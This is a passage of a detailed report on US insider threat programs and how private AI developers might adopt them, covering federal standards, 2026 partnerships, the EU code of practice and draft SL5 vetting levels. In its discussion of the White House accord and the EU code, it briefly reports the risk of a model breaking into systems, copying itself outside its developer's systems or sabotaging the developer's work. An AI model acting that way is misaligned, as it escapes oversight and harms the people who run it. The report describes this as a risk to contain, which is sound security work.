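# Government Insider Threat Programs and Their Use by Private AI Companies

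## What a government insider threat program is

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access will harm an organization, deliberately or through carelessness. An insider threat program is a permanent operation that collects signs of this risk from across the organization, assesses them and arranges a response. US agencies that handle classified information have been required to run these programs since the early 2010s, and contractors that hold such information were given a similar requirement a few years later. Federal agencies now offer the model to private companies that do no classified work, including AI developers. Much of the model is hard to understand without knowing that it was developed to protect state secrets.

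### Who counts as an insider threat

The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), the interagency body that builds these programs across government, reprints the broad official definitions of an insider and an insider threat in its *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). An insider is anyone with authorized access to any US government resource, including people, buildings, equipment, networks and information. The threat is that this person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States.

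The term "insider threat" covers people who have very little in common. A spy works for a foreign state, perhaps for years, and may have taken the job for that purpose. A thief acts for personal gain, such as money, a better offer from a rival, or a head start for a new company. A coerced employee may have no wish to do harm but acts because someone is threatening a relative or calling in a debt. A careless employee sends a file to the wrong address or answers a friendly recruiter too fully, and may never learn that anything went wrong.

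Different motives call for different remedies. A background check may catch a spy with a false history, but it has almost no chance of identifying someone who will be coerced later. Training helps careless employees but does little about thieves beyond reminding them that someone may be watching. A coerced employee mostly needs a safe person to tell. This variety is the basic argument for a standing program that draws on many offices, rather than stricter screening before hiring.

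### Where the model came from

The case that prompted the US programs does not fit neatly into any of those four types. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with a clearance and a legitimate login, copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents from classified networks and leaked them to the website WikiLeaks, which published them in 2010.

According to a White House fact sheet, a committee that the government formed after WikiLeaks proposed a new oversight structure. President Obama established it on October 7, 2011, by signing *Executive Order 13587* (2011), which was published in the Federal Register. The order's opening section still calls for sharing classified information immediately with authorized users around the world, while protecting it better. Every agency with classified networks had to name a senior official, set up a program to detect and prevent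 insider threats, and assess itself each year. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, with staff from the FBI and the national counterintelligence office, and gave it a year to produce standards that would bind the whole executive branch. The order forbids using any of these measures to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

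A later government memorandum, *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*, lists insider threat programs as one of five priorities from 2012. The other four were more technical: removable media, anonymity on networks, access control and auditing.

The president issued the national policy and its minimum standards on November 21, 2012, about six weeks past the deadline. The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) is now housed in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC). Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was considering cuts to the NCSC, but the NITTF still lists training for 2026.

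### The minimum standards

An agency must meet all 26 standards, which fall into six groups. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how the task force judges each one.

Seven of the 26 concern the senior official. The agency head names this person, who runs the program, recommends its budget, writes its policy and reports every year on progress, risks and obstacles. The official must also work with the agency's lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties staff, limit who sees the program's records, set rules for keeping them, and arrange outside reviews. According to the guide, the official should be senior enough to have direct access to the agency head and to deal as a peer with the offices that hold the data, since those offices may not want to hand it over.

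The next group, on gathering and analyzing information, is the center of the model. Each agency must be able to gather information from its counterintelligence, security, computer, personnel and law enforcement offices, review it in one place and respond. The team that does this, the hub, must manage all responses centrally, document every matter and resolve it in good time.

An invented example shows why an organization would want such a team. An AI company has 3,000 staff, of whom 400 can reach its core training code or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone who copies them can run. Forty control the systems that hold the weights. One of the 40 downloads unusually large files late at night for a week, and the computer team assumes this is for an upcoming launch. Human resources knows that she was upset about losing a promotion. A colleague has told the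 security desk that a stranger offered her paid consulting at a conference. Each office, knowing only its own part, would reasonably do nothing. A hub that sees all three facts can decide whether to talk to her, check the logs or leave the matter alone. Most often, there will be an innocent explanation.

Because the hub handles this sort of material, its staff need training in five subjects:

- counterintelligence and security basics
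- the agency's procedures for responding to a concern
- the law on collecting, keeping and using records, including the consequences of misuse
- civil liberties and privacy rules
- the duty to refer certain cases to investigators, above all suspected espionage to the FBI

The government model goes furthest beyond ordinary corporate security in its access to records. Agency heads must direct their offices to give the program regular and timely access, electronic if possible, to whatever it needs to identify and resolve a case. The standards list personnel security files, disciplinary files, polygraph reports, financial disclosures, print logs, requests to do outside work, and records of door access, travel, foreign contacts, payroll and removable media use. Especially sensitive sources, such as an inspector general's files, need a separate procedure. The program must also receive government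 intelligence on what adversaries are trying to do.

User activity monitoring means recording what individuals do on an organization's computers to spot signs of risk. An agency needs the technical ability to do this on all its classified networks. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021), a one-page checklist, divides this into stages, starting with at least one classified network and later covering all of them. The minimum doesn't include monitoring unclassified networks. But every employee with a clearance signs an agreement accepting that activity on any agency network, classified or not, can be monitored and used against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. On-screen banners repeat the warning. The 2024 guide says that programs watch for anomalous behavior and "do not target individuals", but the distinction is narrow because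 the logs have to identify the user to be useful.

The last group is everyone else with a clearance. They get awareness training within 30 days of starting work or gaining access, and every year after that. The training covers how adversaries recruit insiders, what warning signs look like, why reporting matters, and how to do it. The program must verify that people completed the training and run an internal site with a secure way to report a concern.

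The task force has assessed more than 97 departments and agencies against this list. These assessments measure whether an agency has the required parts of a program, such as the official, the hub, the banners and the training records. An agency can have all of them and still miss an insider who poses a threat.

### What the 2018 framework adds

In November 2018, the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) released its *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework*, a set of 19 elements that describe a program more advanced than the 2012 minimum standards require. The elements fall under the same six headings as those standards. Agencies can pick the ones that suit them, and the task force does not formally assess anyone against them. It explained that new standards for all agencies would have produced a "one-size-fits-some solution". Many agencies were then still struggling to meet the 2012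 standards in full.

Some of the elements expand what the program covers. Awareness training goes to the whole workforce, including people without clearances. Monitoring extends to all government devices and computer resources that cleared staff can reach on government networks, because many programs had found that activity on unclassified systems helped to explain odd behavior on classified ones. Other elements change how the hub works. It uses data analytics to establish what normal activity looks like, draws on behavioral science to choose its warning signs, and gives people risk scores based on behavioral and workplace factors. It also runs regular exercises and tracks its own performance with metrics, which makes the framework useful for self-assessment.

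An advanced program can also monitor and independently audit its own staff, a practice the framework calls "watch the watcher". This is useful because a hub holds sensitive information on everyone, so a bad insider there could do more damage than almost anywhere else. It is odd that the practice is voluntary, though the minimum standards do restrict who may see the records.

### The version for cleared industry

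Cleared industry means companies that the government has approved to hold classified information under contract. The 2012 policy covered their staff from the start, and in 2016 the Defense Department added a requirement to run insider threat programs to its manual for contractors, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM). Boston College's *Insider Threats Program* notes that the manual became a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, on February 24, 2021, with six months to comply.

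The duties in this NISPOM rule closely follow the agency standards. *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires the company to appoint a senior official for the program, who must hold a clearance and, except in exceptional circumstances, be a US citizen. The company must also inspect its own program at least once a year, and its top manager must certify the result in writing. The government conducts its own reviews, sometimes unannounced. Other sections of the rule require training, banners and monitoring on classified systems.

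The main difference is that an agency analyzes and responds to the information it gathers, while a contractor must "gather, integrate, and report" it. The eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* directs contractors to report possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism to the nearest FBI field office, and adverse information about a cleared employee to the agency that oversees the contractor. Contractors may not base reports on rumor or innuendo. Courts have held that a contractor might not be liable for defaming an employee in a report that the rule requires. The contractor must also discipline violations on a graduated scale and state in its final report whether an employee acted deliberately, was negligent or showed a pattern of carelessness.

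Under the eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program*, the overseeing agency also gives contractors access to relevant data, advice on training and a channel for reports, so contractors are in effect part of a government system.

The rule is narrow, however. The eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* defines an insider as a member of the contractor's cleared personnel, and it counts harm to the company's own information only to the extent that it affects the duty to protect classified information. If the invented AI company won a classified contract, the rule would cover its cleared employees and the classified work, but normally not the weights of its commercial model.

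### What holds the model up

Three things support the model in government, and none of them appears on the list of 26 standards.

For classified information, someone with authority has decided what is secret, marked it and limited who may see it, and criminal law enforces those decisions. A company cannot classify its own information, because only a government official with written authority can classify information in the first place, according to the eCFR. A company also cannot use the lesser label of "controlled unclassified information" for material in its own systems that it neither got from the government nor made on the government's behalf. Privately trained weights are therefore ordinarily neither classified nor controlled unclassified information.

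Staff consent to investigation as a condition of their clearance. Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, subjects them to investigation before they get access and at any time while they have it. They agree in writing to let investigators see their financial records during that time and for three years after access ends. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title extends the required consent to consumer reports, travel records and the computers they use for government work. People can refuse, but then they do not get the clearance or, in many cases, the job.

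Agencies also have powers to investigate. The 2024 guide cites Executive Order 10450, which lets an agency make inquiries, before or after hiring, when information suggests that employing someone may not be consistent with national security. A hub that finds several worrying facts about one person can refer the case for investigation by the agency or the FBI. A contractor relies on these federal powers, and must open its personnel files to federal investigators and arrange private interviews with its staff.

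### What differs at an AI company

There is a reasonable case for applying the government model to private AI companies. The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) says the same practices can protect sensitive unclassified information, and neither an insider threat hub nor a training course depends on information being classified. The supports that government programs rely on do not transfer as easily.

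An AI company's assets are private property and are protected by trade secret statutes, contracts and in some cases export controls. But the company has to decide for itself what is secret, show that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and often sue at its own expense. It has no general right to its employees' bank or travel records, and any consent it seeks has to comply with employment and privacy law.

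Much of an AI company's valuable information is also in its employees' heads. Model weights are files, so the company can lock them down and log every copy. It can't do the same for what the 400 people with that access know about which training methods worked and which failed. User activity monitoring was built to catch people removing documents, and it does little to protect what they remember.

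AI researchers also change jobs, often to join a direct competitor. California, home to several of the leading AI companies, voids most agreements not to compete. A researcher who talks to a rival, downloads old notes and resigns may be stealing information, or may be doing what ambitious researchers in the field normally do. Staff with security clearances expect scrutiny of such behavior. Even in government, the 2024 guide warns that employees outside the defense and intelligence agencies may hesitate to support a program at first. A research company is even further from defense and intelligence culture than civilian agencies are.

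Finally, many AI company staff are foreign nationals. The NISPOM rule uses that term for anyone who is not a citizen or national of the United States, so it includes someone who has been a permanent resident for twenty years. Non-citizens can get only a limited authorization, up to the Secret level, where their regular duties require it. Government programs could start from a workforce of citizens and treat everyone else as an exception. An AI company that applied the same rule to its 400 most sensitive posts might have to remove some of the people who built the model.

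## What governments offer AI companies, and on what terms

No federal law requires an AI company to run an insider threat program for its commercial work. A company that wants one can use free published advice or join the partnerships that federal agencies began offering AI developers in 2026. It can also take on classified work, but must then follow the rules for cleared contractors. The published advice is mostly about people, while the 2026 offers mostly cover models and computer systems, although one includes help with vetting staff.

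### NCSC's nine elements

The closest thing to a private-sector edition of the government model is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities*, which NCSC wrote with the Covid-19 pandemic fresh in mind. Its intended readers are organizations in 16 sectors, such as power, banking, transport and health care. AI development is not a sector of its own, though information technology is, and NCSC argues that foreign adversaries now target private companies and universities generally. It recommends nine elements:

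1. Recognize that insider threat is a human problem.
2. Set up a dedicated program.
3. Give the subject specialist attention and involve the whole workforce.
4. Bring in every relevant department, including personnel, security, legal and privacy staff.
5. Put a top-level official in charge.
6. Concentrate on the "crown jewels", the assets whose theft or loss would cripple the organization.
7. Get employees to pass concerns upward.
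8. Use monitoring technology as one part of a wider program.
9. Test the program with tabletop exercises and mock attacks.

Much of this repeats the 2012 minimum standards, but as voluntary guidance. NCSC keeps the senior official, the team drawn from several offices, the training and the monitoring, but drops the long list of records that an agency must open to its program. It instead expects a company's departments to cooperate as partners, and it emphasizes helping people far more than the standards do. It wants the program to have crisis intervention, financial counseling and peer support available as well as discipline, and to arrange responses more often than it carries them out itself.

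NCSC's reason is that in the vast majority of documented cases, the insider became a threat over time, usually after showing worrying behavior. That is a good argument for offering help early, but a weaker one for watching everyone for odd behavior, because the documented cases leave out people who behaved oddly and harmed nobody.

Some of the advice suits a research company better than the minimum standards for agencies do. NCSC tells organizations that they need not use the name "insider threat" and warns that staff will always see a program housed in the security department as a security program. It also suggests that open, internet-connected networks may reveal more about behavior than the most sensitive ones. A company that monitored those open networks would watch more of its employees' ordinary work than the minimum standards require of an agency.

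### Does the model suit every organization?

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes the NITTF model as "scalable and applicable to all types of organizations, both public and private", citing its use by the Defense and Homeland Security departments for problems ranging from leaks to suicides. The National Institute of Standards and Technology recognizes the model as a best practice for protecting unclassified information, and a federal committee on building security considers it a strong foundation for preventing workplace violence. Government organizations from large intelligence agencies to small regulators have adopted it.

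This is evidence that the model has been adopted and endorsed, but not that it reduces theft or sabotage at private companies. The agencies are also less varied than they look, because even a small regulator with a few cleared employees can rely on their signed consent and on federal investigators. The claim is strong for the structure of a program, since any large organization can name an official and get its departments to communicate, but weak for the powers that make the government version work.

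NCSC concedes that a formal counterintelligence program is probably not feasible for many companies, but still wants them to build information about foreign adversaries' intentions and capabilities into their risk planning. The invented AI company could adopt all nine elements without anyone's permission. It could name an executive, list its model weights and core training code as crown jewels, and run an exercise on a stolen login. But to find out whether a foreign intelligence service was approaching the 40 people who control its weight systems, it would need someone with access to intelligence.

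### Advice for start-ups and research organizations

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) has also published advice for younger technology companies. In 2024 it joined the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) in a campaign called Secure Innovation. Its campaign page covers insiders alongside cyberattacks, travel, investors, suppliers and foreign laws. The advice starts with a company's most valuable assets, then covers the people who have access to them.

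Its point about growth applies directly to AI developers, which may no longer be able to rely on personal relationships for trust as they expand. NCSC suggests checking candidates' identity, nationality and immigration status, education, work history, criminal and financial records, and references, and searching public sources. It also lists national security vetting, which is available only for access to government classified information. The company still has to find out which of the other checks are legal for each job.

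Once employees are hired, NCSC recommends security training from the first day and again when they change roles, extra support for those in high-risk posts, and monitoring of user activity within privacy law. Its warning signs include debt, unexplained wealth, conflicts at work and changes in work patterns. At a research company, people may also change their work patterns because a training run is going badly. NCSC suggests responding to these signs by helping the employee, which limits the damage from a false alarm.

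The same campaign encourages investors to consider writing security requirements into their funding agreements. An investor may therefore require a start-up, by contract, to follow advice that is otherwise voluntary.

NCSC's Safeguarding Science is an outreach initiative for protecting research and innovation in emerging technologies. This subject is closer to an AI company's work than power grids and hospitals are, but the advice is general, and the company itself would have to turn it into rules for model weights and training code.

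In January 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps owners of critical infrastructure protect themselves, issued guidance on building an insider threat team from several departments, in effect a hub. The guidance has four stages: plan, organize, execute and maintain. CISA followed it with a guide in September 2026. Neither publication gives companies new powers over their staff or new duties to the government.

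### Who answers a request for help

The status of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) is uncertain. Its Secure Innovation page carries a notice that the site is an archive, is no longer updated, and may have broken links. The notice does not withdraw the advice or show that NCSC has closed. But the infrastructure guidelines refer readers to NCSC's website for the NITTF's materials, and in 2025 the government was considering cuts to the center. A company would be wise to save copies of whatever it relies on and check that its contacts at the center still work there.

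The NITTF still offers training, but it has no general duty to design an AI company's program or to judge whether that program is good enough.

A company has to take different problems to different agencies. The FBI handles reports of suspected espionage or theft for a foreign state, while CISA is the more natural contact for questions about setting up an insider threat team. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gives a leading role in the security of advanced AI to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The NSA carries out this role through its AI Security Center. The company still has to decide what to do about an employee.

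### Memorandum 11 and help with vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI for military and intelligence use. In Section 4(c), which concerns the security of the companies that build AI, the president directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help protect the country's most advanced AI. The memorandum is dated June 5 and allows 120 days for this work, so the deadline was October 3, 2026.

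A partnership may include any of six kinds of help:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises that test AI systems by attacking them
- "assisting with personnel vetting"
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like the support that defense contractors get

Only the vetting help is directly about staff, although a company could also use threat intelligence to learn how foreign services recruit its people. The only threat the section names is malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a rival model on the answers of someone else's model, without needing an insider.

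The memorandum does not define help with vetting. It could mean advice on running a background check, or it could mean a search of government records on named employees. The invented company might reasonably want help with the 40 people who control its weight systems. Before handing over their names, it would need to agree with the agency on who gets checked, whether they can refuse, what the company learns, how long the agency keeps the data and how someone can contest a bad result. If the agency warned the company about an employee without giving reasons, the company could not test the warning or explain it to the employee.

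A company can't insist on getting help, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government and the work depends on available funding. The memorandum also doesn't require companies to join, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* treats the partnerships as voluntary.

Companies that sell AI to national security agencies have more at stake. In the same memorandum, the White House tells those agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This condition applies to suppliers, not to companies that only join a security partnership. The largest AI developers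 may well be both suppliers and partners, and they should keep the two sets of terms separate.

Congress has also directed the NSA's AI Security Center to produce guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries. The requirement is in the intelligence authorization act for 2026, which passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. The guidance could help companies with both their computer defenses and their insider programs, but they don't have to follow it.

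### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the two-page text. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the results and makes sure the problems get fixed.

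All four layers concern what models can do and how they behave. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A company could meet all these commitments without screening any employees or setting up a hub.

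The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and according to Mascellino the accord leaves open the possibility of eventually writing the measures into law. The published commitments do not require the standards to cover staff, but they could, since a control on a model offers little protection if one employee can secretly turn it off.

The accord may also increase the number of insiders a company has. The NITTF defines an insider by authorized access, not by employer, so an outside auditor with access to unreleased models is an insider. A company that signs up an auditor still has to decide what the auditor's staff can access and who checks them.

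Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That is a serious criticism of the accord as a way to control models. The gap on insider threats is more basic, because the accord does not call for an insider threat program.

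### The NSA's December statement

On December 8, 2026, the NSA announced that it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence threats that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency as promising that companies can develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". As reported, the statement mentions people only as targets, names no companies, sets out no terms for joining, and does not mention vetting or monitoring.

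The NSA issued its statement about collaborating with AI firms in response to unfavorable news stories on possible restrictions on cryptography research, according to the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. According to those stories, AI labs had paused work in the field under pressure from the agency. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down.

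### When an offer becomes a duty

The clearest case is a classified contract. To get cleared status, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires classified access. It cannot apply on its own just to improve its security. The government examines the company's ownership, leadership and staff. Once approved, the company must follow the NISPOM rule for that work, including the rule's insider threat duties.

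Suppose the invented company puts 60 people on a classified contract. Only those 60 need clearances, and the rule requires monitoring only on the systems they use for the classified work. If the company installs a copy of its model on a classified network, the rule covers that system and the classified information on it, but normally not the commercial copy of the same weights.

The government may require security clearances for sensitive AI-driven cryptography work and limit how far commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The NSA is also considering requiring that it see significant findings in AI code-breaking first. These are proposals, but a clearance rule of this kind would cover a subject of private research, unlike the NISPOM rule, which covers the government's own secrets.

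A rule requiring ordinary clearances could severely affect staff. If nine of the invented company's 20 cryptography researchers were foreign nationals, the rule would exclude all nine, whatever their personal records. The limited authorization available to non-citizens might help a few of them, if the rule accepted it. The company would have to reassign the others or give up the cryptography work.

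Governments can also put pressure on companies without legally obliging them to act. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2, 2026 as voluntary in form, but notes that it sets up classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a government-managed review period before companies release advanced models. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that an NSA official went further in August, saying the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were in the testing program.

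The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such a program is voluntary in name only while the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests, and cites the use of export controls on Anthropic. That dispute is about access to models and government contracts, so it does not show that a company would be punished for declining help with vetting. But the NSA takes part in both the model testing and the security partnerships. A company that invites the agency to discuss foreign spies should expect it to raise model access too, and should decide beforehand what it is willing to give.

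### European and British equivalents

The European Union ties its insider threat measures more closely to law. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that declines to sign the code must show compliance in some other way.

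The code's security measures are also more specific about staff than the American accord. They include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased model parameters or to the systems that control that access. Staff must also be trained to recognize and report insider threats. The code also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy itself outside the company's systems or sabotage the company's work, and calls for measures to contain it.

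At the invented company, the checks would clearly cover the 40 people who control the weight systems and anyone else among the 400 who can reach unreleased weights. It is less clear whether they would cover an employee who can reach only the core training code, because the measure is about parameters. A company that wants to protect its research methods would have to go beyond the code's measures.

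Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, offers advice without a comparable AI law behind it. It recommends assessing the risk of each role, screening people before they start and managing the risk throughout their employment. This has much in common with NCSC's approach, and Britain ran its own Secure Innovation campaign before the Five Eyes version. The emphasis on roles suits an AI company because it gives the company a reason to treat the 40 differently from the other 2,960 without treating everyone as a suspect.

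| Offer | Who is behind it | Staff or systems? | What the company takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine elements | National Counterintelligence and Security Center | Mainly staff | Nothing |
| Secure Innovation | Five Eyes governments | Both | Nothing, unless an investor writes it into a contract |
| Insider threat team guidance, January 2026 | CISA | Mainly staff | Nothing |
| Memorandum 11 partnerships | War and Energy departments, intelligence director, NSA | Mostly systems, with possible help on vetting | Whatever terms it agrees with the agencies |
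| White House accord | The president and six companies | Models | Four layers of checks, with no legal force |
| NSA collaboration | NSA | Models, research and people | Terms not public |
| EU code of practice | European Commission | Both | Commitments that help show compliance with the AI Act |
| Personnel security advice | Britain's National Protective Security Authority | Mainly staff | Nothing |
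| Classified contract | The contracting agency | Cleared staff and classified systems | The NISPOM rule for that work |

### The choice facing the company

Using guidance alone is the cheapest option and leaves the company in control. The company can start at once, include foreign nationals on the same terms as everyone else, and skip any advice that does not suit a research organization. Its employees also know that it is not passing their names to an intelligence agency. But the company learns about foreign threats late, from the news or its own incidents, and can rely only on ordinary employer checks.

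A partnership with agencies can give a company threat information it lacks. For example, a warning that a foreign service is posing as a recruitment firm would be useful to all 400 people with sensitive access, and the company would not have to share any information about them. Some briefings will be classified, so a few executives or security staff may need clearances. Help with vetting is harder to accept, because employees bear most of the risk if the information is wrong. A company can accept the briefings and wait to accept help with vetting until it has the terms in writing.

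Getting part of the firm cleared makes sense for a company that wants classified work. The government investigates the people involved, and the company gains a formal reporting channel and an outside inspector. In return, the company must separate that work from the rest of its business and staff it almost entirely with citizens. A subsidiary can make this easier, provided the parent is either cleared too or formally excluded from the classified information.

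A classified contract is a poor way to protect a commercial model. In a hypothetical company, 400 people have sensitive access and 60 work on a classified contract. If 25 people were in both groups, the other 375 with sensitive access would still have no government clearance. The company would need its own insider threat program for them, so it should build that program first, using the published guidance, and add threat briefings when an agency offers them on acceptable terms.

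## Deciding what to protect, which jobs are sensitive and who runs the program

When a federal agency starts an insider threat program, its classified information is already marked, and it has rules for grading how sensitive each job is and a requirement to appoint a senior official. An AI company has to settle all of this for itself before it vets or monitors anyone. It should start with the assets, because it can't tell which jobs are sensitive until it knows what it is protecting.

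### Listing the crown jewels

The first step is to list what the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) calls crown jewels, the assets whose loss would harm the company most. Foreign adversaries may target any employee with access to them, so the program can also use the list to decide where to concentrate its analysis and training.

An AI company's list would probably have four main entries: model weights, the core training code that produces them, unpublished methods, and security designs. Unpublished methods include everything the company has learned about which training techniques work, even if no one has written it down. Security designs, such as the layout of the systems that hold the weights, have little commercial value but would help a thief reach the other three.

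An insider can also do harm by changing something without stealing it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts the data that goes into a model as a critical asset, because an attacker could use it to corrupt the model or plant a hidden weakness. It also counts the model's outputs, which a rival could use to copy the model. On that view, someone who can edit training data has a sensitive job even if she can't download anything valuable.

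A long list of assets to protect is expensive. In the same draft standard, the construction rules for a company's buildings depend on whether it is guarding only against the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also against sabotage and the theft of methods. Each added asset also puts more people in the sensitive group. A company would do well to leave off anything it could lose without lasting damage, such as the code for its public website.

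For each entry, the company then has to find out where the copies are, who can access them and what one person could do alone. This is fairly easy for the invented company's weights and much harder for its methods.

### Why ideas are harder to fence off than weights

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for RAND, a US policy research organization, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A company can keep its model weights on a few secured servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

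The size of a secret greatly affects how a company can protect it. The weights of a leading model are an enormous file, so Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. Even if every other defense failed, a thief could not get the whole file out quickly. The limit would not protect a method that a researcher can explain in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights. The experts they consulted rated human spying, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible routes even for the least capable attackers. These ratings are informed opinions, not counts of real thefts, but a recent criminal case is consistent with them. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a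 listening device in a company conference room. Controls on weight files would not stop such a device from recording conversations.

The main remedy in the RAND report is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a company can rely on guarding a few crown jewels when its most useful ideas are so easy to pass on. They describe five levels of protection for insights, each matched to a more capable attacker:

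- Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good security, which many leading AI companies may already have.
- Level 3 adds formal data classification, divided networks and an insider threat program, and gives meaningful protection against insiders and organized criminals.
- Levels 4 and 5 add isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help.

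A company can protect different assets at different levels. It might give its weights level 4 protection and its insights level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But it can't protect its insights while neglecting its weights, because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods used to produce them.

The invented company therefore needs two lists. One covers files and can be short and exact. The other covers methods, and it has to go project by project and name the people who know each method, because there may be no single file to lock.

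### How government grades jobs

Federal agencies grade a job before they investigate the person who will fill it, a step called position designation. The job's risk level depends on how much the holder could harm the agency's work or integrity through misconduct. Agencies also grade its sensitivity, meaning whether the holder could materially harm national security, and how badly. Federal regulations divide sensitive jobs into three grades, for potential damage that is significant or serious, exceptionally grave, or "inestimable". Risk and sensitivity together determine how deep the investigation goes.

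Many jobs are important even though they don't involve secrets. RAND's work on federal vetting describes public trust positions, whose holders could damage government operations or public confidence. The hiring agency decides whether someone is eligible for such a position when it judges their general suitability. If a job is sensitive or requires classified information, the agency can sponsor the applicant for a security clearance.

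The grade belongs to the job, so it is not a judgment of the holder's loyalty, and it does not depend on rank. At the hypothetical company, a junior engineer who administers the weight storage would get a higher grade than the head of marketing. This part of the government model suits private companies well because they need no special legal power to grade their own jobs.

### The draft SL5 standard

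Thiergart and colleagues published a draft version of position designation for AI companies in March 2026. Their draft addresses Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of a scale from RAND's earlier report on model weights. SL5 describes defenses that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers. The draft's threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

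The six authors wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders and data center operators, and one working group deals with personnel security. MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, lists Thiergart as chief executive of Security Level 5, an organization that is building mock data centers in coordination with AI companies.

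Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge help from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and four people at Anthropic, including Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer. They also name former security leaders from Google DeepMind and the NSA, and state that being listed does not imply endorsement.

The document is version 0.1 of a proposal, and no law requires a company to follow it. It is meant to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5.

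Under the draft, a company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the job's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. Level 1 is ordinary corporate access, and Level 5 is for custodians of the weights, who work in closed compartments. Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definitions, including those of the three middle levels, to a separate framework document. The company also assigns levels to outside developers. It reviews each job's level every year and whenever the job's duties or access change.

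Vetting is more thorough at higher levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form, and levels 4 and 5 add interviews with the person and their references. How often people are vetted changes less, from every 18 months at level 1 to every 13 months at level 5. Monitoring increases more steeply. At levels 1 and 2 it consists of periodic criminal record checks and account audits, while at level 5 custodians' activity on the compartmented systems is monitored intensively.

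The draft's levels are based on access to models and infrastructure, which is easier to measure than knowledge. A senior researcher who knows every unpublished method but cannot access the weights could get a lower level than a technician who services the weight servers. The findings of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that this would be a mistake. A company that adopts the levels should treat knowledge of its most valuable methods as a reason to assign a higher level.

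### Sorting the invented company's staff

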